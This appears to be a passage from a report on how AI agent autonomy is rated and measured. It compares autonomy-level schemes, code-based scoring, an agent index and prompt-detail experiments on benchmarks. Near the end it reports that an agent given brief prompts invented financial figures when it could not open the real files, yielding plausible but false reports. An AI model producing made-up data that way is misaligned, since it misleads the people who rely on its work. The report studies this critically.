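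*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ties autonomy to advancing capability. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, and it lists the capability that "unlocks" each level of autonomy. Using AI as a consultant, for example, becomes likely with a narrow system at expert level or with an early form of AGI. Fully autonomous agents become likely only with general systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults. Capability makes a level feasible, but designers and users still choose whether to use it. For instance, people learning to drive will need a car that can't drive itself, even when other cars can drive themselves everywhere.

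The role names in Morris and colleagues' scheme are easy to misread because they describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues' names describe the user. For example, a "consultant" is an AI system that a person asks for advice at Morris and colleagues' level 2, but a person whom the agent consults at Feng and colleagues' level 3.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adds the requirement that an agent at level 3 judge for itself when to give control back. An example is a surgical robot that sutures a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room alone but needs help with a new obstacle is at level 2.

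| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: tasks done independently | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Mirsky: what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | None | No AI | Follows a fixed program |
| 1 | Operator | One | Tool | Supports a person's actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Several | Consultant | Does well-defined sub-tasks alone |
| 3 | Consultant | The majority | Collaborator | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over |
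| 4 | Approver | All, in certain circumstances | Expert | Works alone within constraints; a person can override it |
| 5 | Observer | All | Agent | Works alone in all conditions |

The schemes differ most in how they rate an agent that asks for help. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult humans, while in Feng and colleagues' scheme a level 5 agent has no way to consult anyone. Suppose an agent does the whole contracts task, stopping once to ask whether the catering contract belongs on the list. It could qualify for level 5 under the first scheme but for no more than level 4 under the second. A claim that a product has "level 4 autonomy" is therefore almost meaningless unless the vendor names the scheme.

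### Code inspection

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues rated agents from their source code. They studied ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for running one or more language-model agents. They first divided autonomy into impact (what the system can do to the world) and oversight (how far people can monitor and direct it).

Impact has two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it acts in. The actions range from conversation alone, to using a fixed set of tools such as a particular search engine, to running any code the agent writes. The environment may be the machine the agent runs on or a Docker container, a sealed-off space from which a program can't directly alter that machine.

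Oversight has three attributes. Orchestration covers how agents pass work to each other, especially whether anything limits the number of exchanges. Human-in-the-loop covers when the system asks a person for input. Observability is whether the user can see what the system is doing, which a dashboard allows much better than a log file meant for developers.

The rater then searches the code for the settings that control each attribute and converts them into a score of lower, middle or higher autonomy. The last column of the table gives the result for one application, GPT-Academic.

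| Attribute | What the rater looks up | Lower | Middle | Higher | GPT-Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code-execution setting | Off | Off, but the agent's instructions tell it to execute functions | Not switched off | Higher |
| Environment | Container and browser settings | Container, browser not set up | Container, browser set up | No container | Higher |
| Orchestration | Limit on rounds or automatic replies | One at most, or never used | More than one | No limit | Higher |
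| Human-in-the-loop | Human-input setting | Always | At termination, or mixed | Never | Lower |
| Observability | Logs and displays | Display for the user | Logging, caching or tracing | Nothing of the kind | Middle |

Under these rules, GPT-Academic can run any code it writes directly on the user's machine and continue for any number of exchanges. It also keeps some record of its work and asks for human input after every step. However, a person may not review every step, because AutoGen lets a developer combine the "always" setting with an automatic reply. In that case, the agent waits for a while and then continues without the person.

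Most of the ten applications had less supervision than that. Eight could run arbitrary code, seven ran outside a container, and seven never consulted the user. The applications' developers had mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. Rating an application therefore partly means rating the framework it is built on, and framework developers could make many agents safer by changing a few defaults.

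Applications with several agents are harder to score. Cihon and colleagues describe two, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one sub-agent needs a person and the others don't. The final scores put Dream Team at "higher" and GraphRAG at "lower", though both seem to fit the "mixed" case, which belongs in the middle. The paper also reports that no system scored "lower" on observability, but its results table has five at "lower" and none at "higher". The discrepancy is presumably a slip.

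Three researchers scored every application and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The researchers attribute the low figure for actions to custom tools and additional frameworks, which can let an agent do things that the AutoGen settings don't show.

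The figure for actions may look worse than it is, because kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Eight of the ten applications received the same score for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If the individual ratings had the same spread as the final scores, chance agreement was 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for actions, but only 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 for orchestration. The kappas then imply nearly the same observed agreement, about 78% for actions and 80% for orchestration. This is a rough reconstruction from ten applications, and raters from outside the project might agree less. Still, the low kappa for actions is probably due as much to the similarity of the applications as to careless reading.

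### The AI Agent Index

Code inspection needs code, which most vendors don't publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, instead used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers to describe 30 agents available at the end of 2025. They ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. They assigned autonomy levels using the five user roles, and the results differ sharply by type of product:

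| Type of product | Number | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow platforms, while the customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | (same 13) | 3 to 5 |

A chat assistant usually performs one set of actions and waits for the next message. A browser agent such as Perplexity's Comet keeps working until it finishes, with little chance for the user to steer it. Morris and colleagues had expected full autonomy to become likely only with far more capable systems, but vendors evidently began offering it sooner.

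A single product can span several autonomy levels. Ordinary chat in an assistant is level 1, while the "deep research" mode in the same window can be anywhere from level 3 to 5. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent at 2 to 4, which extends beyond the typical range for its category. They point out that users may not anticipate when a request in an ordinary chat window will trigger consequential actions on the web.

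HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents, and the autonomy level depends largely on the business. A business that builds an agent from HubSpot's templates works at level 1 to 3. The finished agent's actions require approval by default, but it can also be set to start automatically when a customer record changes and run in the background without approval, which is level 5. Breeze is one of four products for which the researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent, although an off-switch is the one control that Feng and colleagues consider essential at level 5.

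Two features of the method limit what readers can conclude from the ratings. Agents had to reach a minimum level of autonomy to enter the Index, so the Index can't show how common low-autonomy agents are. Staufer and colleagues set that minimum by equating Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 with level 2, where the user is a collaborator. But an A.3 system does most of its tasks independently and relies on a person for critical decisions, which sounds more like level 3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user.

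Agreement between raters is also hard to judge. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or just under 3%. But the fields include release dates and prices, which careful people rarely disagree about, and a reviewer who checks a colleague's answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently. The 3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often two people would give the same agent the same level. Developers could have caught some errors, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

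### From permissions to behaviour

An agent's design is good evidence of granted autonomy. If the harness blocks payments, a rater can confirm this from the design in minutes, whereas a hundred test runs without a payment would leave some doubt. The design is much weaker evidence of exercised autonomy, which depends on what the agent and its user do with their permissions.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents around the clock on virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, no restrictions on tool use, and permission to change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. The software also had a check-in every 30 minutes and a scheduler for timed jobs, both meant to let an agent act unprompted. An agent could have written itself a to-do list and worked through it over successive check-ins.

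The agents rarely used the check-ins and the scheduler to act on their own. They usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Technical faults may partly explain this, since both tools often failed during the study. But even after the repairs, the researchers didn't see agents use them this way without explicit instructions. A rater who looked only at the agents' permissions would have expected them to be far more independent.

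Shapira and colleagues place these agents at Mirsky's level 2 because they could send email and run commands by themselves but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, which level 3 requires. A rater couldn't have learned this from the configuration, which can show that an agent has a way to call for help but not whether it calls at the right moment. Testing that requires giving the agent a task it can't do.

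Reading autonomy from a design can also overstate oversight, because an approval prompt counts as oversight even if the user approves everything by reflex. Feng and colleagues similarly object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose assisted evaluations, in which a standby helper records how much help the agent needs. Cihon and colleagues concede much of this and present code inspection as a preliminary check to complement tests of running agents, a purpose it seems well suited to.

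### The case against a single ladder

Even an accurate reading of an agent's design may not fit on one scale. Among the AutoGen applications, GPT-Academic scores higher than AutoTx on actions, environment and orchestration, and the two tie on observability. But GPT-Academic asks a person at every step, and AutoTx never does. If lower, middle and higher count as 1, 2 and 3 points, GPT-Academic totals 12 and AutoTx 11. If a safety team counts the human-in-the-loop score twice, AutoTx totals 14 and GPT-Academic 13. The order depends on the weights, which can't be determined from the code. Cihon and colleagues sensibly leave the five scores separate.

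A scheme based on user roles has the same problem, though it is less visible. The strong agent from the contracts example plans the whole job itself, which is typical of level 3 and above, but it waits for approval before every action, which is typical of level 1. Raters have to decide which matters more, and they could reasonably disagree.

American defence planners ran into this problem long before language-model agents existed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made the criticism in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), recommended in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". They wanted designers to use a framework for deciding which functions to give to the computer and which to the human.

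The board's definition of autonomy, quoted in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), helps explain why. It describes autonomy as a capability that enables "a particular action of a system" to be automatic or, within limits, self-governing. On that definition, autonomy belongs to actions, and a whole system has a single level only if all its actions share that level. A drone might hold its altitude automatically, propose a route for the operator to accept, and leave the choice of target to a person. Calling it a "level 3 drone" would hide that a person chooses the target, which is the fact people care about most.

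Defenders of levels reply that regulators and companies have to sort agents somehow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, a regulator would hold very different agents to the same standards, which would overburden some and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. To avoid merging different dimensions into one scale, they rate autonomy separately from efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality, and combine the four ratings into an "agentic profile". An adviser that only recommends trades and a program that executes them can then receive different efficacy ratings, whatever their levels of autonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) likewise separates levels of supervision from levels of autonomy, which it treats as a capability.

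Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, give the most practical defence of autonomy levels in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They argue for few levels with plain meanings, because lawyers and risk managers take part in reviews alongside engineers, and people will ignore an overly complex scheme or apply it inconsistently. But they accept that a single scale wrongly combines what an agent can do with what a company should allow, so they use two five-level scales. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permitted autonomy, and then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application.

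The company has kept two deployed systems one autonomy level below the highest at which they could operate. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole process from a general goal, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to advise because a wrong equipment choice can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

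These cases show that two short ladders can support a sensible decision, but the ladder of permissions mixes the breadth of an agent's role with its right to act. At the lowest step, an agent carries out a small task whenever a person calls it. At the next step up, it has a broader role but loses the right to act, because it may only make recommendations and people do all the executing. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much judgements about levels vary between applications to future work, so their claim that simple levels lead to consistent reviews remains untested.

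Autonomy levels seem defensible as a rough filter, for instance to decide which agents need a full safety review, since a mistake only leads to some extra work or a second look. They are a poor basis for comparing two products. A buyer would learn more from a list of each agent's main actions that states whether the agent may take each action alone, who can reverse it and whether the customer can change the setting.

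## An experiment with brief and detailed prompts for twelve finance tasks

An agent's design doesn't show how well it copes with less information about a task, but an experimenter can test this by giving it the same task once with a brief prompt and once with a detailed one. Milsom did this for twelve tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do, calling the brief prompts "high autonomy" and the detailed ones "low autonomy". The agent scored about 20 percentage points higher with the detailed prompts. But those prompts also told the agent where to find the files, which probably explains more of the improvement than its reduced freedom does.

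### The simulated office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark set in an imaginary software company. The company's intranet has a file store, a chat system, a project tracker and a code repository, and a language model plays the colleagues the agent can message. Twelve of the 175 tasks are in finance. In one, the agent fills in a section of an American tax form using two spreadsheets and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

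Xu and colleagues tried to write each brief clearly enough that a human worker could finish the task without further instructions from the user, though the worker might need to ask a co-worker. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o in OpenHands, an open-source harness, still completed only 8.6% of the tasks and none of the finance tasks.

Milsom used the same model and harness, and again the agent completed none of the original finance tasks. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the scores are of little use for judging today's agents. The experiment's design is more useful, because anyone who varies a prompt to study autonomy will run into the same problems.

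For the new tasks, Milsom removed the code repository, added EspoCRM, a client-records system, and supplied invented data on five clients. Nine of the twelve tasks are mainly calculations, such as adding up a client's assets, projecting a pension or working out capital gains. The other three also require the agent to communicate, by reporting in the chat whether someone's savings would cover six months of expenses, arranging a meeting, or sending quarterly figures to stakeholders.

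No person intervened in any run. The agent worked until it declared itself finished, and only simulated colleagues could answer its messages. All the runs were therefore equally autonomous by the minimal-intervention part of Milsom's definition, and they differed only in the prompt.

Scripts then graded the results by recomputing the correct figures from the source files, and a language model judged only the chat messages. Recomputing matters because a grader that checks only form can give full marks to invented data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that one benchmark gave a made-up set of records the same score, 0.987, as the correct set.

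Milsom reports scores out of 49 points, calling them "checkpoints". The tasks have only 42 separate checks, of which five are worth two points and one is worth three.

### Two versions of each brief

The detailed version of a brief differs from the short one in five ways:

| Element | Brief version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | "Find the relevant data" | Names the tables and documents, prefers local copies, forbids made-up data and repeated downloads |
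| Tools | Left to the agent | Names the systems to use and how to reach them |
| Output format | A report | Fixes the file name, the columns or wording, and the location |
| Computation rules | None | States the method, such as how to apply tax bands or compound growth |
| Delivery | Implied | Requires an action the grader can see, such as an upload or a formatted message |

As in the contracts example, some of these changes supply facts, such as a file path, and others take decisions away from the agent. For capital gains, the detailed brief prescribes "first in, first out", which treats the shares a client bought earliest as the first ones sold. The agent might otherwise have to choose a method itself. A fixed wording for the output removes a choice that hardly matters and also supplies a fact, namely what the grader will accept.

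The contrast is weaker in practice than it appears in the table. Milsom compares only one pair in detail. In that pair, the agent has to find where the percentages listed for a trust's beneficiaries in the client records differ from those in the trust deed.

| Aspect | Brief version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find discrepancies and produce a CSV file | Reconcile the percentages by following a list of steps |
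| Sources | Address of EspoCRM, names of two tables, location of the deed | The same, plus paths to local copies |
| Access | Not specified | Read local copies first; download once if they are missing |
| Steps | Left to the agent | Find the trust's ID, note the recorded percentages, read the deed, match the names, write the file |
| Columns | Name, percentage in the records, percentage in the deed | The same, plus the difference |
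| Rows | Not specified | Either all beneficiaries or only the discrepancies, as long as the agent is consistent |
| File name and folder | Trust ID with a fixed ending, in the client's folder | The same |
| Delivery | Save in the client's folder | The same, plus an explicit upload |

An office worker would find the brief version quite thorough, since it already names the files, the columns and the place to save the result. The detailed version mainly adds a sequence of steps, which a competent agent could work out for itself, and the fact that local copies exist, which the agent would otherwise have to discover. Even the detailed version lets the agent choose which rows to include.

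### The scores and what they cost

The agent did better with the detailed prompts on both measures of success. A task counts as resolved only if it passes every check.

| Measure | Brief prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Points | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average steps per run | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average model cost per run | $0.137 | $0.124 |

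The detailed prompts reduced the total cost of the twelve tasks by only about 16 cents. The agent spent 18.9 cents less on arranging the meeting, 16.3 cents less on categorising expenses and 11.8 cents less on capital gains, which Milsom attributes to fewer wasted attempts. Its score didn't improve on any of these three tasks. The other nine tasks together cost about 31 cents more than with the brief prompts.

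These figures also leave out the time it takes to write a longer prompt. At $20 an hour, one extra minute of writing costs 33 cents, as much as the detailed prompts save in about 24 runs. A firm might recover that cost by reusing the same prompt every week, but not if it writes a new prompt for each job.

### Where the ten extra points came from

Milsom writes that accuracy improved on most tasks. But converting the reported percentages into points shows that four tasks account for the whole difference:

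| Task | Points available | Brief | Detailed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension projection | 4 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Trust beneficiaries | 4 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Net worth | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Asset aggregation | 5 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Five other computational tasks | 18 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Three communication tasks | 14 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Any further gains would have to cancel out against losses, and Milsom reports no task that got worse.

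The weights also make the improvement look larger. In asset aggregation, three points depend on one line of text that states the total. The agent gained five or six checks out of 42, so if every check counted equally, the improvement would be 12 to 14 percentage points instead of 20.

Milsom attributes all four gains to better access to data. With the brief prompts, the agent often ran into login pages or error codes when it tried to open a file, and then it either stalled or made up figures. In both versions, the agent's workspace contained copies of the files that it could read without logging in, but only the detailed prompts pointed to them.

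This explanation is convincing for asset aggregation, where the agent with the brief prompt never opened the three files it had to add up. The pension task is harder to interpret because the extra points there must include the two for accurate yearly projections, which require both the right data and the right compounding method. The detailed prompts help with both, so either kind of help could have raised the score.

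More detailed prompts didn't help with the communication tasks, because the agent's messages failed to send or it left tickets open in the project tracker. Telling an agent exactly what to write and to whom doesn't help if it can't operate the chat system.

### Whether the graders were fair to the brief prompts

An agent with a brief prompt is at an unfair disadvantage if the grader requires something that only the detailed prompt states. *Relic* (2026) accepts hidden tests but not hidden requirements. If a task asks for an error log, for example, the grader shouldn't require one exact string that the agent has never seen. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts such a mismatch as a fault in the task, even if the agent also made mistakes. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in web applications, human reviewers check that the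 task description contains every value the grader looks for.

The beneficiary task passes this test because its grader requires the three columns named in both versions and ignores the extra column in the detailed version.

The net worth task is more doubtful. Half of its points depend on a text file that contains only the words "Net worth:" and the correct amount in pounds. Milsom writes in one place that the task files specify the exact phrasing, but in another that the detailed versions add fixed wording. If the brief version didn't specify the wording, an agent that wrote "The client's net worth is £250,000" would have lost two points even if the figure was correct.

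Milsom also gives two explanations for the points the agent lost on this task, first strict formatting and later a failure to reach the data. The score fits the first explanation better. With the brief prompt, the agent earned two of the four points, which it could do either by opening the files and adding them up correctly or by writing the correct figure in the correct form. Both required the data, so the agent probably had the right answer but presented it wrongly. The score would be the same whether the prompt omitted the wording or the agent ignored it.

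### One run per task

Milsom gives one score for each version of each task, apparently from a single attempt, and no measure of how much the scores vary.

A sign test is a simple way to check whether the four gains could be due to chance. It ignores the eight tasks that didn't change and asks how often the other four would all move in the same direction if each was equally likely to go up or down:

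p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The factor of 2 is included because four losses would have been as striking as four gains. A result this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence. Because only four tasks changed, no stronger result was possible. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 would take six gains and no losses, since five gains would give p = 0.0625. If net worth improved only because of its formatting, three gains remain and p rises to 0.25.

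Points within a task aren't independent, because an agent that can't open a file will usually fail everything that depends on it. On one task in *SaaS-Bench*, an agent registered a customer as an individual instead of a company, and four later checks failed for that reason alone. A standard test of two proportions, comparing 24 successes with 34 out of 49, would give a more impressive result (p of about 0.04), but only by treating all 49 points as independent.

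Chance also affects each run. In *SaaS-Bench*, the model Qwen 3.6 Plus attempted the same expense claim three times and scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, although the software started in the same state each time. If Qwen had received a detailed prompt on the first attempt and a brief one on the third, the extra detail would have appeared to raise its score by 0.70.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation over 60,000 runs on a set of 500 programming tasks. The same agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, with a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Averages over fewer tasks vary more. If the finance tasks varied as much individually, an average over twelve of them would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √(500/12), or 10 points, and the difference between two such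 averages would have one of about 14. This estimate is rough because the models and tasks differ and partial credit may reduce the variation. Still, a gap of 20 points is not far outside what two identical sets of prompts could produce.

Repeating the runs would have helped more than a better statistical test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison of single runs reliable, because it describes only those two runs and not how the two systems usually behave.

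### Execution, information and freedom

Milsom argues that the detailed prompts are meant to test whether an agent can reliably carry out a realistic workflow once the business rules are unambiguous. Evaluators can then trace a failure to access, computation, formatting or delivery. This is Milsom's answer to the anticipated objection that the detailed prompts simply make the tasks easier.

This is a good reason to use detailed prompts. If an agent is told a file's name, columns and folder and still doesn't produce it, the wording of the prompt isn't to blame. But the argument doesn't justify treating the difference in results between the two versions as the effect of autonomy. If the detailed prompts test execution, the brief ones also test searching for files and guessing what the grader wants, so the difference combines the effects of all these added demands.

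The experiment uses the same job, data, checks and agent for the brief and detailed prompts. This makes it much better than comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but it still doesn't hold difficulty constant.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a score is evidence about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. Their argument is about the harness, but it also applies to prompts. When Milsom lists the steps and the agent follows them, Milsom deserves part of the credit for the plan.

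The tasks where the choice of method should matter most show no effect of freedom, but they test it only to a limited extent. The agent got full marks for capital gains with either prompt. The "first in, first out" rule made no difference because each row of the trade file already pairs a purchase with its sale. On the tax threshold task, the agent made mistakes with the tax bands under both prompts and got the same score. A computation rule might have raised the score only on the pension task, where the detailed prompt also gave directions to the data.

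In Milsom's favour, an agent that works alone ought to look in its own workspace before it gives up on a file, and one that fails to find the local copies is less self-sufficient than one that does. The brief prompts therefore revealed a real weakness in this agent's ability to search. But it doesn't follow that the agent would have done worse if it had known about the copies and been free to choose its own method. A third version that added only the file paths to the brief prompt would have helped to separate failures to find the files from poor choices of method.

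The most important result for an employer is probably that the agent with the brief prompt invented financial data when it couldn't get the real files for expense categorisation and asset aggregation. A manager who didn't check would have received a plausible report based on invented figures. Milsom found much less of this with the detailed prompts and credits the agent's better access to real files. But those prompts also forbade made-up data, and a firm could add that instruction to a one-line prompt without telling the agent anything else about the task.

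## Experiments that shorten prompts or withhold information

Milsom's detailed prompts added facts, steps and formatting rules together, so the 20-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Other researchers have made narrower changes. Some changed only the prompt's length or tone, some removed step-by-step directions, and some removed facts that affect the correct result, in a few cases letting the agent ask for them. Performance barely fell when a prompt only became less formal or less prescriptive, but it fell sharply when the prompt no longer stated what the user wanted.

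### Length and tone

The simplest way to test the effect of prompt length is to make a prompt longer without adding information. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, wrote 18 versions of the prompt for each of 24 small programming tasks. One version repeated the task word for word. Others kept the goal, the acceptance criteria and the test command but added an instruction, such as to think deeply. The main experiment used six large open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5, and produced 4,644 valid runs. Weinberger and Hozez fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before they looked at any results.

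Repeating the whole brief in the prompt left the cost of a run about the same. Adding one sentence that asked the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one made the models reason 2.4 to 7.4 times as much. Agents typically worked out about three extra solutions and discarded them. The success rate was 96.5% with the ordinary prompt and 95.2% with the request for several approaches.

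The success figures are less informative than the costs because agents solved nearly all of these tasks anyway. The repetition test also lengthens a complete prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when someone shortens one.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of a prompt affects how well coding agents perform. The tasks came from SWE-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent repairs or extends open-source software from a written report. The researchers rewrote the formal reports in the casual style that developers use with coding agents, but kept all the information. On average across four models, the share of bugs fixed changed by 0.0 percentage points and the share of feature requests completed fell by 1.8. None of the eight differences (one per model and task type) was statistically significant.

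Shortening a real prompt usually removes information as well as words. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed expectations about format. Professionals from the relevant occupations judged the results. GPT-5, the only model in this experiment, did worse with the shorter prompts and especially struggled to work out the context, though the text doesn't say by how much its performance fell.

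Like Milsom's experiment, this one mixes several changes. An agent that can't find a table in a 40-page file has a different problem from one that chose the wrong layout for a slide. The comparison may also have favoured the human expert, because GDPval's graders normally compare a model's work with an expert's, and that expert presumably knew everything in the full request. Patwardhan and colleagues present the short version as a test of working out what to do and where to get the inputs, which is part of professional work. That description fits the missing directions well, but it only partly fits the missing format rules.

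### Step-by-step directions

A prompt can state the goal completely and still leave the method to the agent. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraceBench, a benchmark that isolates the difference between giving an agent only the goal and also giving it the method better than the other experiments do. It has 169 tasks in ten mobile apps, which agents operate on real Android phones by tapping, swiping and typing. Each task has a concise instruction, which gives the goal and any necessary constraints, and a detailed one, which also lists each step of a route that a person has checked.

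Eleven models attempted every task once with each instruction, which gives 1,859 matched pairs.

| Measure | Detailed | Concise | Concise minus detailed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 639 (34.4%) | 655 (35.2%) | +0.9 points (−1.9 to +3.7) |
| Share of required steps completed | | | −3.0 points (−4.6 to −1.5) |
| Share of actions that left every valid route | | | +5.2 points (+3.3 to +7.2) |

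The interval for success is narrow enough to suggest that detailed directions probably help these agents by less than two percentage points on average, if at all. About two-thirds of the runs failed, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The directions kept agents closer to the intended route, mainly on longer tasks. When the reference route had more than six steps, agents with the concise instruction covered 5.0 points less of it. On shorter tasks the difference was indistinguishable from zero. An agent can sometimes reach the goal without taking every listed step, so covering less of the route isn't necessarily a fault. The extra detours are more clearly a fault, since GraceBench counts an action as a deviation only if it leaves all the acceptable routes. For someone who uses agents to test an app, a detour can spoil the data even if the agent reaches the goal.

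Concise and detailed instructions led to nearly the same number of successes, but often in different pairs. Only the concise run succeeded in 229 pairs, and only the detailed run in 213. With concise instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 10 points lower and GUI-Owl, a model specialised for operating screens, scored 7 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.9% with both. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between models, but chance probably accounts for part of it, because each model had only one attempt per instruction, in live apps whose content changes.

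The agents managed without directions because the missing information was on the screen. An agent told to open a shop's list of special offers can look through the menus to find it. The concise instruction therefore gave the agent more freedom without hiding anything that determined the right answer.

### Facts the agent can find for itself

Some task descriptions leave out facts that an agent can find with enough work. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) varies how much of this work the agent must do across three levels. Agents have to reproduce the results of 90 published papers using the papers' code and data. The questions about each paper are the same at every level, and only the supplied material differs.

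| Level | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | Written instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe for building the right computing environment | Run one command, then find the answers |
| Hard | Written instructions only | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers |

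The best agent, which used an OpenAI model from 2024, answered all the questions correctly on 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones. Siegel and colleagues adapted the agent to each level, so the 39-point gap reflects small differences between its versions as well as the material missing from the hard tasks.

They call the three levels a "ladder of difficulty", whereas Milsom calls a similar change in the brief a change in autonomy. The hard level is the most autonomous if a shorter brief means more autonomy, but all three are equal if autonomy means working without intervention, because nobody helps the agent at any level. "Difficulty" is the better word here, since withholding the material makes the same agent more likely to fail without giving it any new permissions.

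CORE-Bench also shows that giving an agent more information can reduce the work it has to do. A Dockerfile specifies which software to install, so it settles decisions the agent would otherwise have to make. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run, which supplies most of the finished job.

How much the missing material lowers an agent's score also depends on the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the same type of agent scored 35.6% on the hard level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. It did better because it was better at installing and running other people's software, not because it had a longer brief or more freedom.

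*RealSWE* tests which information in a prompt helps coding agents and which they can do without. Kim and colleagues examined 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with stray context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark reports they examined were that sparse. They then built 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests) in which they could add or remove individual fields of information. Seven models attempted each version three times. When the prompts had the same mix of information as real requests, success rates fell by an average of 6.4 points (range 4.0 to 8.0). The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests.

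To find out which fields mattered, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on progressively sparser briefs.

| Type of task | Field removed | Average change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Additional context, environment details and steps to reproduce the bug, together | −1.8 points |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | −8.0 points |
| Feature request | Motivation for the feature | −3.4 points |

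Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file. An agent without instructions for reproducing the crash can create an empty file and try it. But it can't find out by running the code whether the program should display a warning or return an empty list, and the tests may accept only one of those. That probably explains why the desired behaviour mattered so much more than the other fields. Removing it significantly reduced the performance of all four models, while removing the motivation did so for only one model when each was analysed individually.

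These results also separate the effect of a brief's length from that of its content. For bug fixes, a problem statement with the desired behaviour scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher than one with additional context, depending on the model. Each brief had one extra field, but the additional context was of little use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested were not the strongest available in 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for the leading models.

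Agents don't always look for facts they could find, and a prompt can discourage them from searching. Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. It did no harm on well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, 3 of 5 runs failed the hidden tests because the agents didn't open a requirements file in the project. None of the 5 runs with the ordinary prompt failed. Five runs are very few, but the mechanism is plausible.

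### Removing facts and allowing questions

Some facts are known only to the user, and an agent that lacks them has to guess or ask. It is hard to tell from a brief alone which facts these are and which the agent could recover on its own. *LHAW* therefore removed pieces of information and observed what agents did without them.

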